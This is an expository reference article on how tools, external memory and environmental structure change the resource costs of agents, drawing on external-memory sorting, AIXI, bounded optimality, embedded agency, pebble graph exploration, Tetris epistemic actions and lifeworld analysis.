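# How Access to Tools and an Environment Changes What an Agent's Resource Use Costs

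## What does a cost model count, and what does it assume about the agent?

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Chess programs and people are both agents. Choosing well uses resources. An agent needs time to work out what to do and memory to store what it has learned, and some agents also pay for energy or for answers to their questions. A cost model specifies which operations and resources count and how much each costs. The agent's budget is the amount of a counted resource that it may use.

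Theories of rational agents with limited resources mostly give the agent a fixed budget and treat it as sealed off from its environment. Few real agents are like that. Someone who writes a phone number on a pad no longer has to remember it. A laptop can send a heavy calculation to a larger machine and wait for the result, and a company that runs short of computers can buy more. In all these cases, costs inside the agent fall, but other costs tend to appear, such as time spent waiting, effort spent checking the answer, and sometimes a bill that someone else has to pay. Computer scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have each studied part of this shift. This section starts with the sealed agent because its cost model determines what counts as a saving.

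### Sorting under two cost models

Sorting a file shows how much the choice of cost model matters. The textbook model assumes that the whole file is in memory and counts only comparisons between two items. Sorting N items then takes about N log₂ N comparisons. No method that works by comparing items can do much better, because N items can be in N! different orders, each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible, and log₂(N!) is close to N log₂ N. For 2³⁰ items, roughly a billion, that is 30 × 2³⁰, or about 32 billion comparisons.

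*The Input/Output Complexity of Sorting and Related Problems* (Aggarwal and Vitter, 1988) starts from a setting where this count is misleading. Banks had to sort each day's checks by account number overnight. Their files were far too large for a computer's internal memory, and the bottleneck was moving data between memory and disk. The external-memory model therefore describes a machine by how many records fit in memory (M) and how many move together in one block (B). Moving one block between disk and memory counts as one unit, and operations on records already in memory are not counted.

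Under this rule the smallest possible number of transfers for sorting is, up to a constant factor,

> (N/B) × log(N/B) / log(M/B)

which is N/B times the logarithm of N/B to the base M/B. The file fills N/B blocks, so N/B is the price of touching everything once, and the ratio of logarithms gives roughly the number of times the program has to go through the file. Take N = 2³⁰, M = 2²⁰ and B = 2¹⁰. The file fills 2²⁰ blocks, memory has room for 2¹⁰ of them, and the ratio is 20/10 = 2. Sorting costs about 2²¹ transfers, some two million, where the textbook model gave 32 billion comparisons. (Constants are left out here. Each pass both reads and writes every block, so a real program would make nearer 2²² transfers.)

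Counting transfers also distinguishes methods that make the same number of comparisons. The University of Southern Denmark lecture slides *I/O Efficient Sorting* compare two versions of merge sort. Both first sort the file one memory-load at a time, which in this example leaves 1,024 sorted runs on the disk. The standard version then merges runs two at a time and needs ten more passes through the file. The multiway version keeps one block from each run in memory and merges them all in a single pass. Both versions make about ten comparisons per item while merging, but the standard version makes five times as many transfers overall.

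With a slightly different task, the ranking reverses. Suppose that every item already carries its final position and the program only has to move it there. In memory, the best method is the obvious one of putting each item straight into its place, which takes N steps. Sorting the items by position would take thirty times as many. On disk, direct placement takes about one transfer per item, or 2³⁰ in total, because consecutive items usually belong in different blocks. Sorting by position takes about 2²¹ transfers, which is 512 times fewer. A second set of slides from the University of Southern Denmark concludes that sorting needs fewer transfers in almost every practical case. Aggarwal and Vitter show that direct placement needs fewer only when memory and blocks are extremely small relative to the file.

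The differences are also large when measured in time. Vitter (2008), in *Algorithms and Data Structures for External Memory*, says that an access to internal memory takes several nanoseconds and an access to a magnetic disk several milliseconds, about a million times longer. At five milliseconds a transfer, moving the billion items one by one would take two months, while the 2²¹ transfers of the sort would take about three hours. The 32 billion comparisons, at a nanosecond each, would add half a minute. Vitter also warns against running a program written for internal memory on a file that does not fit there and relying on the operating system to fetch blocks as needed. Such a program may need on the order of N log(N/B) transfers, which in this example is ten thousand times the optimum.

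Both models are reasonable. Setting M = 2 and B = 1 in Aggarwal and Vitter's bound gives the familiar N log N, so the textbook count describes a machine that has room for two items and fetches them one at a time. The textbook model counts computation and has no external storage to fetch from, while the external-memory model counts only fetches.

### Agents with a sealed budget

Theories of rational agency involve the same sort of choice, though their authors seldom call it a cost model. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an extreme case, AIXI, an ideal agent with no limit on computation. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives its action for each situation, and the best policy collects the most reward.

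AIXI is not told which environment it is in. It considers every program that is consistent with its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over these weighted programs. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could carry out this procedure.

AIXI economises on experience. The theory measures how few cycles the agent needs before it acts well, and Hutter uses code-breaking to show how this differs from measuring computing time. In the RSA cipher, the public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can read the messages. Recovering the primes from the key takes an infeasible amount of computation, but the key determines them, so AIXI has almost nothing to learn from experience.

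To get something computable, Hutter cut AIXI down to AIXItl, where t stands for a time limit and l for a length limit. It works with a pool of candidate programs:

1. Before acting at all, it goes through every possible proof up to a set length and keeps the programs that provably never overstate the reward they expect.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for at most t steps. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward, and a program that runs over time gets an estimate of zero.
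4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, measured by the estimates a program can justify, as any program that stays within the time limit t and length limit l and has a proof justifying its estimates. AIXItl needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per cycle, plus a one-off setup that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. Even with l set to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the bound allows for about 10³⁰ program runs per cycle. The limits apply only to the candidate programs, and the agent that chooses among them goes far beyond both t and l. The agent isn't penalized for being slow, because the environment in Hutter's setup reads an action only once the agent has written it, however long that takes.

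Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, let the world move on while the agent thinks. They separate the agent into an architecture M, the machine, and a program l that runs on it one time step after another. Write L_M for the set of programs that M can run, **E** for the environments that the agent may face, each with its probability, and V(l, M, **E**) for the expected utility of running l on M in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent is one that runs the program

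> l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M

or in words, the best program for the given machine. The older ideal of perfect rationality maximises over all conceivable ways of responding to observations, whether or not any program could respond that way in time. Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess to show the difference. A program that searches every line to the end of the game will find the best move, and it will lose on the clock. On a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, however, only finitely many programs fit, and at least one of them has the best expected score. Nobody knows which. But the standard is one that some program meets, and perfect rationality lacks that property in any environment of interest.

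In this framework, the utility function accounts for time, and how it does so determines which program is best. Consider three decision procedures of the kind that Russell and Subramanian analyse, which produce decisions of quality 0.2 in two seconds, 0.5 in five seconds and 0.7 in seven seconds. With a deadline at six seconds, the five-second procedure is best. If the utility function instead subtracts 0.05 per second and sets no deadline, the seven-second procedure is best, with a net utility of 0.35 against 0.25 for the five-second one. As with the sorting methods, the best choice changes with the cost model even though the procedures stay the same.

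The more recent *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines the task of an agent that never stops learning as maximising its long-run average reward subject to a limit on computation. Because this limit restricts how much information can be retained, the agent typically keeps earning less reward than one with perfect knowledge would, however long it learns. Forgetting a fact that will never matter again doesn't reduce its reward.

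Hutter's agents and those of Russell and Subramanian differ greatly in what resources they may use, but both approaches assume that the agent's resources are separate from the environment's. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They exchange messages over shared tapes, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. In Russell and Subramanian's definitions, the machine M is constant. The agent's actions change the environment's state, but nothing in the environment can slow M down or fill or expand its memory. The budget in Kumar and colleagues' objective likewise comes from outside the problem.

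An agent modelled this way is dualistic, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because no event in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy.

The assumption still allows a dualistic agent to leave itself a note, since writing is an action and reading is an observation. In Russell and Subramanian's setting, the time it takes to go back to the note would even lower the utility. But the definitions don't allow an action to make M bigger or smaller, and the formula for l_opt selects a program for a given machine. Hutter noticed this difficulty in a short passage on robots. A robot's computing depends on its battery, which is part of the physical world.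 The robot may work perfectly until the battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, too late to learn that it should have recharged.

### Agents inside their world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describe the alternative, which they call embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of its environment and made of the same material. They group the resulting problems under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Decision theory here concerns an agent that cannot treat its environment as a function from actions to outcomes, and subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that work against each other. The resource problems fall mainly under embedded world-models and robust delegation.

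An embedded agent is smaller than its world. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every course of action. An embedded agent can do neither in any straightforward way. An exact model of its whole environment would have to include a model of the agent that is as big as the agent itself.

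An agent is limited in what it can compute as well as in what it can store. It might know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe exactly, which could be a short description, and still be unable to work out more than a rough outline of what follows from them. MIRI calls this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Classical Bayesian theory has no place for it because the theory assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply, which in a cost model amounts to assuming that inference uses no resources.

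MIRI accepts that an idealised theory can be useful even if it can't be run, and that AIXI helps explain agents that roughly follow Bayes's rule over a good enough set of hypotheses. But AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than anything it has to learn about. An agent inside its world cannot even approximate that advantage, so MIRI rejects the defence that real agents simply approximate AIXI as well as their hardware allows.

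This can be shown mathematically in at least one case, that of AIXI. AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is among those it considers, which are all of a certain computable kind. AIXI itself is not of that kind, so an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the set and the guarantees no longer apply, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

Restricting the agent's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. Vanessa Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that limiting the programs an agent considers typically makes it computable but still far too slow. Some sets of hypotheses allow efficient learning, but they exclude the possibility of irreversible mistakes, such as stepping off a cliff, and are too simple to describe the real world. An agent with only enough compute for simple hypotheses must also expect that none of them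 is true.

Where the budget comes from changes as well. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, represent the agent as an automaton, a machine with a finite internal state, that occupies a bounded region of a much larger computational world. They prove that the size of its internal state limits what the agent can do. Kumar and colleagues have to impose a limit on computation by hand; here the limit follows from the agent's being a part of something bigger, and it holds however large the agent grows. (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already rewritten Hutter's definitions in 2012 so that the environment itself runs the agent.)

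Delegation raises a different difficulty. An agent with long-term plans has to pass them on to a successor, a helper or a later version of itself that has learned a great deal. If the recipient is more capable, the agent lacks the resources to check its work by repeating it. A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem with its future self. It starts out large enough to hold every hypothesis, and learning only rules some out, so it already contains the agent it will become. Embedded agents have to revise their beliefs with limited resources, and MIRI observes that agents that depart from Bayesian updating tend to end up in conflict with their future selves. None of the dualistic definitions separately accounts for the difficulty of trusting a more capable recipient.

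### Five entries for the account

When an agent has tools and an environment, a single figure for "cost" obscures too much, so the list below separates five entries. The arrangement is this reference's own, not taken from the works above. It relies on an agent boundary, which defines which parts of the world count as the agent. The right-hand column applies each entry to the program that sorts 2³⁰ items.

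| Entry | What it covers | In the sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal time | Computation inside the agent boundary | About 32 billion comparisons |
| Internal memory | Storage inside the agent boundary | Room for 2²⁰ items |
| Access cost | Reading from, writing to or querying anything outside the boundary, waiting included | About 2²¹ block transfers |
| Checking cost | Establishing that an outside result is reliable | Reading the file through once, if another machine did the sorting |
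| Third-party cost | Costs of the agent's activity that fall on someone else | Delays for other programs that need the same disk and memory |

The textbook model of sorting counts only internal time. Aggarwal and Vitter's model counts accesses to external storage and treats internal memory as a fixed limit. Bounded optimality accounts for internal time through the utility function and for internal memory through the choice of machine M.

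Checking and third-party costs are easy to overlook, and the sorting example shows that they need not be small. Suppose the program sends its file to an outside service and gets it back sorted. Reading through the result to check the order takes 2²⁰ transfers, half of the 2²¹ that the sorting bound gives for sorting the file locally. Confirming that the service returned every item unaltered would take more work.

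A program's memory use can also affect third parties. Vitter notes that the logarithmic factor in the sorting bound grows when other processes share the memory. If a neighbouring program takes 31/32 of it, M falls from 2²⁰ to 2¹⁵, the ratio of logarithms rises from 2 to 4, and the sort needs twice as many transfers. A count of the neighbour's own resource use would not include these extra transfers.

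The entries come in different units, so adding them up requires conversion rates, which the cost model has to supply. The entries also depend on what counts as part of the agent. If the disk counts as part of the sorting program, its 2²¹ transfers move from access cost to internal time. Philosophers who defend the extended mind, the view that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, would redraw the boundary for people in much the same way.

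## How can the surroundings save an agent memory and information?

An agent with little memory can leave marks in its surroundings and read them later. The simplest case is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a row of symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Suppose it has to decide whether the brackets in a row match, as they do in (()()) but not in (().

No finite automaton can check whether the brackets balance in rows of every length. If an automaton with 1,000 states reads rows of only opening brackets, from one bracket up to 1,001, two rows of different lengths must leave it in the same state, because there are more rows than states. If both rows are then extended with the number of closing brackets that the shorter one needs, the automaton gives the same answer for both, although only the shorter row is balanced. The argument works for any fixed number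 of states. An automaton that can move back and reread the row also fails if it cannot write.

A machine that can write on the row of brackets needs only a few states to check whether they match. It moves right until it reaches a closing bracket and crosses it out, then moves left to the nearest opening bracket that isn't crossed out, crosses that out too, and repeats. If a closing bracket has no partner, or an opening bracket is left over at the end, the brackets don't match.

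The marks replace a counter. A machine that counts the brackets currently open could check 1,000 opening brackets followed by 1,000 closing ones in a single pass of 2,000 moves, with a ten-bit counter. The crossing-out machine needs only about three bits, but it goes back and forth for every pair and makes about two million moves on the same row. So it uses about two thirds less internal memory but makes about a thousand times as many moves. This comparison doesn't count the row as memory, much as the external-memory model counts block transfers but not the disk space that holds the blocks.

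### What a pebble is worth

Computer scientists have worked out how many marks can stand in for how much memory when an agent explores an unknown network. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) studies an agent that has to visit every vertex of a graph, a network of points joined by edges. The graph is like a cave whose chambers look the same and have no names, though the passages out of each chamber are numbered. When the agent enters a chamber, it sees how many passages there are and which one it came through. Its memory, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of its number of internal states.

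Without markers, an agent needs on the order of log n bits of memory to explore every graph of up to n vertices, and that much is enough. If it has pebbles that it can drop, recognise and pick up again, it needs only a constant amount of memory, whatever the size of the graph, and on the order of log log n pebbles. For a million vertices, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is a little over 4. For a trillion, they are about 40 and a little over 5. The actual requirements are constant multiples of these figures. Squaring the size of the graph therefore doubles the memory needed without pebbles, but an agent that uses pebbles needs only a few more of them.

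So few pebbles are enough because a pebble stores information by where it lies. If the agent can walk a fixed route past 1,024 different chambers, one pebble on that route can record any number from 1 to 1,024, which is ten bits. The algorithm builds up its memory in this way:

1. The agent follows an exploration procedure due to Omer Reingold, using very little memory. That is too little to cover the whole graph, but the number of different vertices it reaches grows exponentially with the bits it has.
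2. It lays a constant number of pebbles along this route. Their positions hold more information than the agent could hold internally.
3. It uses the pebbles as a larger memory, runs the same procedure again, reaches many more vertices and lays further pebbles there.

After about log log n rounds, the agent has the log n bits of memory that full exploration requires. If it reaches fewer vertices in a round than its memory should allow, it must have seen the whole graph, so it stops and walks back to the start. Reingold's procedure on its own can stop only if it is given the graph's size.

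The agent needs more time because it has to walk to a stored bit to read or change it, though the total number of moves remains polynomial in n. A simpler construction by Disser and colleagues turns any agent with s states into one with six states and log₂ s additional pebbles (rounded up). The new agent makes at most three moves for each move of the original. It encodes the original agent's state by which pebbles it carries and which it leaves on the floor. After each move it has to go back for the ones it left behind, so it crosses the same edge three times.

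How much memory that construction saves depends on what counts as part of the agent. Disser and colleagues treat pebbles as physical objects that take up none of the agent's memory. But an agent with ten pebbles can carry any of 1,024 combinations, and its next action may depend on which one it is carrying. If the pebbles it carries count as part of the agent, they add ten bits to its memory. The main result still holds under this stricter count, because about log log n pebbles add only about log log n bits, far less than log n.

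An agent with (log n)^0.99 bits of memory, just short of what it would need to manage without pebbles, still needs on the order of log log n pebbles, as does an agent with constant memory. If helper agents replace the pebbles, a team of agents with constant memory also needs on the order of log log n members, even though the helpers can move and make decisions.

Marks can also make a task possible that was impossible before. In earlier work recounted by Disser and colleagues, Lothar Budach proved that no agent with finite memory can explore every maze drawn on a square grid. Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed that such an agent can do so with two pebbles to use as marks, and Frank Hoffmann showed that one pebble is not enough. Pebbles help much less on graphs with one-way edges, where an agent can't walk back to a mark. Even with as many pebbles as there are vertices, an agent there needs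 memory at least proportional to n log Δ, where n is the number of vertices and Δ is the largest number of exits from any vertex.

### Marks that a learner happens to see

Crossing out brackets and dropping pebbles are steps in procedures that people designed. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) ask whether a learning agent can benefit from marks without being told to make or use them. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

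They define an observation o as an artifact of a different observation o′ if the agent can observe o only after observing o′. In their example, a reader named Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she next sees a folded page, she knows that she once saw an unfolded one.

Their main theoretical result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns how much of its history an agent has to keep. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Take a history H that contains at least two observations, one of them an artifact. The theorem guarantees a sequence H′ with one observation fewer that is just as informative about the next observation, O_{t+1}:

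> I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′)

To prove it, Martin and colleagues delete the earlier observation that the artifact reveals. Say that it came k steps ago. The chain rule of information theory then divides the information in the full history into the part that remains in H′ and the part that only the deleted observation adds:

> I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′) + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t−k} | H′)

The artifact is still in H′ and determines what the deleted observation was, so deleting that observation loses no information and the last term is zero. An agent can repeat this step for each further artifact, as long as each one reveals a different observation.

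The proof assumes that k is known, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Alice can infer from a folded corner that the page was once flat, but not whether she stopped reading yesterday or last month. If the date affects what she will see next, she still has to remember it. The theorem also leaves out the effort of reaching an artifact. In the proof, the agent is already looking at the artifact, so it doesn't have to store it or go anywhere to find it, but an agent that has walked away from its mark would have to walk back.

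Martin and colleagues connect artifacts with memory by comparing an environment that contains artifacts with a copy in which noise makes every inference from them uncertain. An agent externalizes memory if it performs better with the artifacts than any agent of the same design and equal or lower capacity can in the copy. Capacity is proportional to the number of parameters the agent can learn. In practice, they look for a small agent with an artifact in view that does at least as well as a larger agent without one. The difference in capacity is an upper bound on how much memory the environment has taken over.

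### A visible path on a grid

The experiments use a 13-by-13 grid of cells. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent sees the 3-by-3 block of cells around it as a 24-by-24-pixel image. It can't see the walls, the goal or its own position. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns one point and returns to the start. No other move earns anything, so the total reward is the number of times the agent reached the goal.

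Martin and colleagues tested two kinds of learner. Linear Q-learning estimates each action's future reward as a weighted sum of the pixels in view, with one weight per pixel for each action. The researchers limited its capacity by cropping the image, so an agent with 16 weights per action sees only the central 4 by 4 pixels. The other learner, DQN, makes the same kind of estimate with a small neural network. They ran each condition with 30 random seeds and tested the comparisons for significance at the 5% level. The table gives the linear learner's average total reward by number of weights per action.

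| What the agent can see | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
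| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The smallest agents show the clearest result. An agent with 16 weights per action earned 6,467 points when it could see the shortest path, more than three times as much as an agent with 64 weights per action earned without a path. The upper bound on externalized memory in this comparison is 48 weights per action. Sixteen pixels are enough because a few of them show whether the path runs across or up and down, and the agent can learn to move accordingly instead of learning what to do in each of the 169 cells separately.

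The effect is smaller in the neural networks. A network with two layers of 16 units earned 4,191 points with the shortest path in view, and a larger network with three such layers earned 3,657 without it. Martin and colleagues leave DQN's replay buffer, a store of up to a million past transitions from which the network learns, out of their measure of capacity because it is the same size in every condition. That is fair when comparing two networks, but the capacity figures therefore cover only a small part of what a DQN agent stores.

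The researchers knew the map and the position of the goal, so they could find the shortest path and draw it for the agent. An agent without the path has to discover both by wandering, and it gets no reward until it first reaches the goal. The figure of 48 weights therefore reflects the benefit of starting with the path already marked on the floor. A full account would also include the researchers' work in finding and drawing it.

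The fading-trail experiment is a better test of what an agent can save by its own efforts. Each move leaves a few pixels of path between the old cell and the new one, and the pixels gradually disappear. The agent makes no extra moves to lay the trail. The researchers ran only the linear learner because DQN failed to learn a good policy in these changing surroundings.

With its own trail, the agent scored slightly higher at every capacity, but the evidence that the trail replaced memory was significant only at 256 weights. There it scored 7,599 points, against 6,434 for the 400-weight agent without a path. The 400-weight agent was a weak comparison, since it did worse than the 256-weight agent without a path, which scored 6,842. The trail's advantage over that 256-weight agent is only about 1.4 standard errors. At 16 weights, the agent's own trail raised the score from 184 to 250, while the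 ready-drawn path raised it about 35-fold.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from memory. Agents with 256 weights and landmarks beat agents with 400 weights and no landmarks, even though the landmarks are geometric shapes unrelated to anyone's movements. The largest linear agent did as well with the misleading path, which veers away from the goal, as with the shortest one. Martin and colleagues conclude that the agents aren't merely following paths. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that any fixed feature makes the cells easier to tell apart, so the agent needs fewer weights to choose correctly in each.

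The control grid doesn't separate these explanations, because it isn't free of artifacts in the sense of the definition. Every episode begins in the same cell. Any view that occurs only elsewhere therefore tells the agent with certainty that it has already seen the starting view, whether or not there is a path. The experiments show what happens when a path or a landmark becomes visible, and the theorem explains only part of that. (Martin and colleagues also argue that their paths meet criteria that philosophers have set for external memory, which matters for where to draw the agent boundary.)

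### What a decision costs in bits

If landmarks help an agent, its surroundings can save it resources without recording anything about its past. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, calculates such savings for an agent that writes nothing and remembers nothing. The only resource it uses is the information about its current situation that it needs to act.

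Let S be the state the agent is in and A the action it takes. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The cost of a decision is the mutual information between state and action:

> I(S;A) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)]

Here p(s) is the probability of being in state s, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. The fraction compares the agent's behaviour in one state with its average behaviour. If the agent behaves the same way in every state, the fraction is always 1, so its decisions require zero bits and it could act without observing its state. An agent that always goes north in half of the states and always goes east in the other half needs one bit per decision. With four actions, a decision can require at most two bits.

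Using less information usually means earning less reward. Polani finds the best compromise by choosing the policy that minimises

> I(S;A) − β × E[Q(S,A)]

where Q(s,a) is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, E is the average over states and actions, and β sets how much reward counts relative to information. When β is very large, the result is the policy that needs the least information among those that earn the highest reward. As β approaches zero, the agent becomes blind. In between, the best policy has a simple form, with π(a|s) proportional to p(a) × exp(β Q(s,a)). The agent starts from its usual mix of actions and departs from it in a given state only as far as the extra reward justifies.

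Polani applies this to a grid of 11 by 11 cells, in which the agent can move north, east, south or west. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, so the value of a policy is minus the average number of steps. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is and still loses a point. The goal is in the top right corner in one version and in the centre in another. A third version keeps the goal in the corner but shuffles the labels of the four actions separately in each cell. The shuffled labels stay fixed, so "north" might always move the agent west in one cell and south in the next.

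| Version | Best value | Information needed for it, per decision | Value with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the corner | −10.1 | 0.166 bits | −14.5 |
| Goal in the centre | −5.5 | 1.17 bits | about −205 |
| Goal in the corner, labels shuffled | −10.1 | more than 1.1 bits | below −222 |

The first two information figures follow from counting cells. With the goal in the top right corner, an agent in most cells can go either north or east and stay on a shortest route, so it can choose between them at random without looking. Only the ten other cells in the top row and the ten other cells in the right-hand column have a single correct move, and knowing which one takes one bit. The agent therefore needs one bit in 20 of the 120 cells outside the goal, or one sixth of a bit on average, which matches Polani's 0.166.

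With the goal in the centre, the agent always has to know roughly where it is. In 100 of the cells, two of the four directions are correct, and narrowing four equally common directions down to two takes one bit. In the other 20 cells, which are in line with the goal, only one direction is correct, so the decision takes two bits. The average is (100 × 1 + 20 × 2) / 120, or 1.17 bits.

The difference is even greater for an agent with no information. With the goal in the corner, it can keep tossing its coin between north and east. It eventually hits a wall and slides along it to the goal, and the whole trip takes on average only about four steps more than the shortest route. With the goal in the centre, the agent has nothing to guide it and can only wander at random. It takes about 205 steps to finish, even though the shortest route from a typical cell is shorter than in the corner version.

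After the action labels are shuffled in each cell, the walls no longer reduce the information the agent needs. The walls, the grid and the shortest routes are unchanged, and someone watching the best agent from outside would see nothing unusual. In the standard theory of such decision problems, which doesn't count the information an agent uses, the two versions are equivalent. But the agent now has to recognise each cell to know which label will take it north or east, so the information it needs rises about sevenfold. It no longer has a body that behaves the same way everywhere, and so it no longer fits Polani's description of an embodied agent as one that "takes its actions with it".

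These figures come from a model, so their relevance to real organisms depends on his premise that processing information takes significant resources. He cites biological evidence for this, but the model has no fixed conversion rate from bits to energy or time, and β is a free parameter. The measure also omits the resources needed to learn and store a policy. In the shuffled grid the agent has to store a list of what the labels do in each cell, while in the original grid it needs only a rule or two. Counting storage as well would probably widen the gap between the two grids.

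### Turning a piece to see whether it fits

Polani's agent does not rearrange its surroundings, but people often do so in the middle of a task to make the next decision easier. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call a physical action epistemic when its main function is to reduce the agent's memory use, mental steps or errors. A pragmatic action brings the agent physically closer to its goal. Tying a string around a finger and partly sorting the nuts and bolts before assembling something are both epistemic actions.

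They looked for epistemic actions in the video game Tetris, where time is so short that unnecessary moves should hurt a player's performance. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time onto a board ten squares wide, and the player tries to fill complete rows. One keystroke turns the falling piece 90 degrees, and another moves it one square to the side. If players chose where a piece should go before moving it, a piece with four distinct orientations should need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned their pieces more often than that, and sometimes did so within 100 milliseconds of a piece's appearance, too early to have chosen a place for it.

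Kirsh and Maglio argue that Tetris players turn pieces on the screen to avoid turning them in their heads. A physical turn can take as little as 100 milliseconds, while they estimate that a mental turn of 90 degrees takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. They base the estimate on a pilot study in which three players judged whether two pieces were the same shape or mirror images. They add that turning a piece on the screen spares the player from remembering the rotated image and the fits already tried, but they inferred this saving rather than measuring it.

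The comparison of times probably exaggerates the advantage of turning the piece on the screen. The plotted reaction times range from about 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, for pairs of pieces between zero and half a turn apart, so much of each reaction time must have been spent looking at the pieces and answering. If the time rises steadily with the angle, as it appears to, a mental quarter turn takes at most about 350 milliseconds. The 100 milliseconds for a physical turn is close to the fastest that players can press keys, and their average interval between keystrokes was about 250 milliseconds. Turning the piece on the screen still looks quicker, but perhaps by less than the factor of eight or more in the raw figures.

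Two other habits help Tetris players get or check information. One is turning a new piece as soon as it starts to appear. The piece enters gradually from the top of the screen, and at first several shapes may look alike. Turning it at once lets the player see the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when neither the visible part of the piece nor its starting column was enough to identify it. When asked, none reported noticing that pieces start in different columns.

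The players' other habit was to move a piece all the way to the wall and back before dropping it, apparently counting squares to confirm the column. This check took a few extra keystrokes. Players made it before about 1% of drops, mainly when the piece had far to fall and a misjudgement was more likely. The most skilled group normally dropped pieces from about 16 squares up, but from about 20 when they had made the check.

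Researchers disagree about whether such actions are part of expert play. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, report that as people learn Tetris, they make a growing share of moves that they later undo. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite among 59 players in 173 games, using "complementary" as a later name for epistemic actions. They counted these actions by five criteria. The loosest included any piece that moved both left and right, and the strictest included only pieces that touched a wall and came back by at most three squares. The best players did not use these actions more than weaker players by any of the criteria. By the two loosest, the frequency rose with skill among the weaker players and then fell as skill increased further.

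Part of the disagreement may come from who took part. Destefano and colleagues infer that the players in the earlier work had reached only about the level of their own two weakest groups, in which case both studies could be right about the players they observed. Classifying the moves is also difficult. A piece that goes to the wall and back may show a player checking the column, or one who has just noticed a better place for it. They also reject the early turn as an example, because no amount of thinking could have revealed the hidden part of the piece. (Pieces in their version of the game appear whole, so their data can't test this habit.)

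Destefano and colleagues accept that people sometimes act instead of working something out in their heads. They expected this to become rarer with practice because practice speeds up mental work, so turning a piece on the screen loses some of its advantage over imagining the turn. On this view, players use whichever method is more efficient at their level of skill. An outside aid may therefore save a beginner a lot of effort but save an expert none, even if using it takes the same effort for both.

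### Workplaces that make decisions easier

People also arrange their surroundings long before they need them. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) uses the word "lifeworld" for an environment together with the customs and tools that structure what people do in it. The same kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef than for a mechanic. The paper lists many ways such arrangements leave people less to remember or work out. Shops keep butter in the dairy section, so shoppers don't have to learn where it is in each shop. A cook with enough pans doesn't have to schedule their use. On an assembly line, the position of a part shows what has to happen to it next.

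The last example is a case of what they call externalized state, in which an object's position or condition records how far a task has progressed. They demonstrate it with their program Toast. Versions of Toast that seem to have very different control structures actually share the same one, but differ in their conventions for recording the state of the task in the objects around them.

Conventions also need upkeep, and the people who do it may not be the ones who benefit. Agre and Horswill's main example is sterility in a hospital. Nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile, and testing every object before use would be impractical. Hospital staff instead follow rules that make it obvious, so that a tongue depressor in its paper wrapper is clean and one in the bin is dirty. A doctor who picks up a wrapped one has almost nothing to decide, because other people have already done the cleaning,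 wrapping and throwing away. That work doesn't depend on how many decisions it saves, since the staff would still wash their hands and disinfect the bathrooms if the hospital had no patients for a while.

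## What does it cost to ask an outside source and to check its answer?

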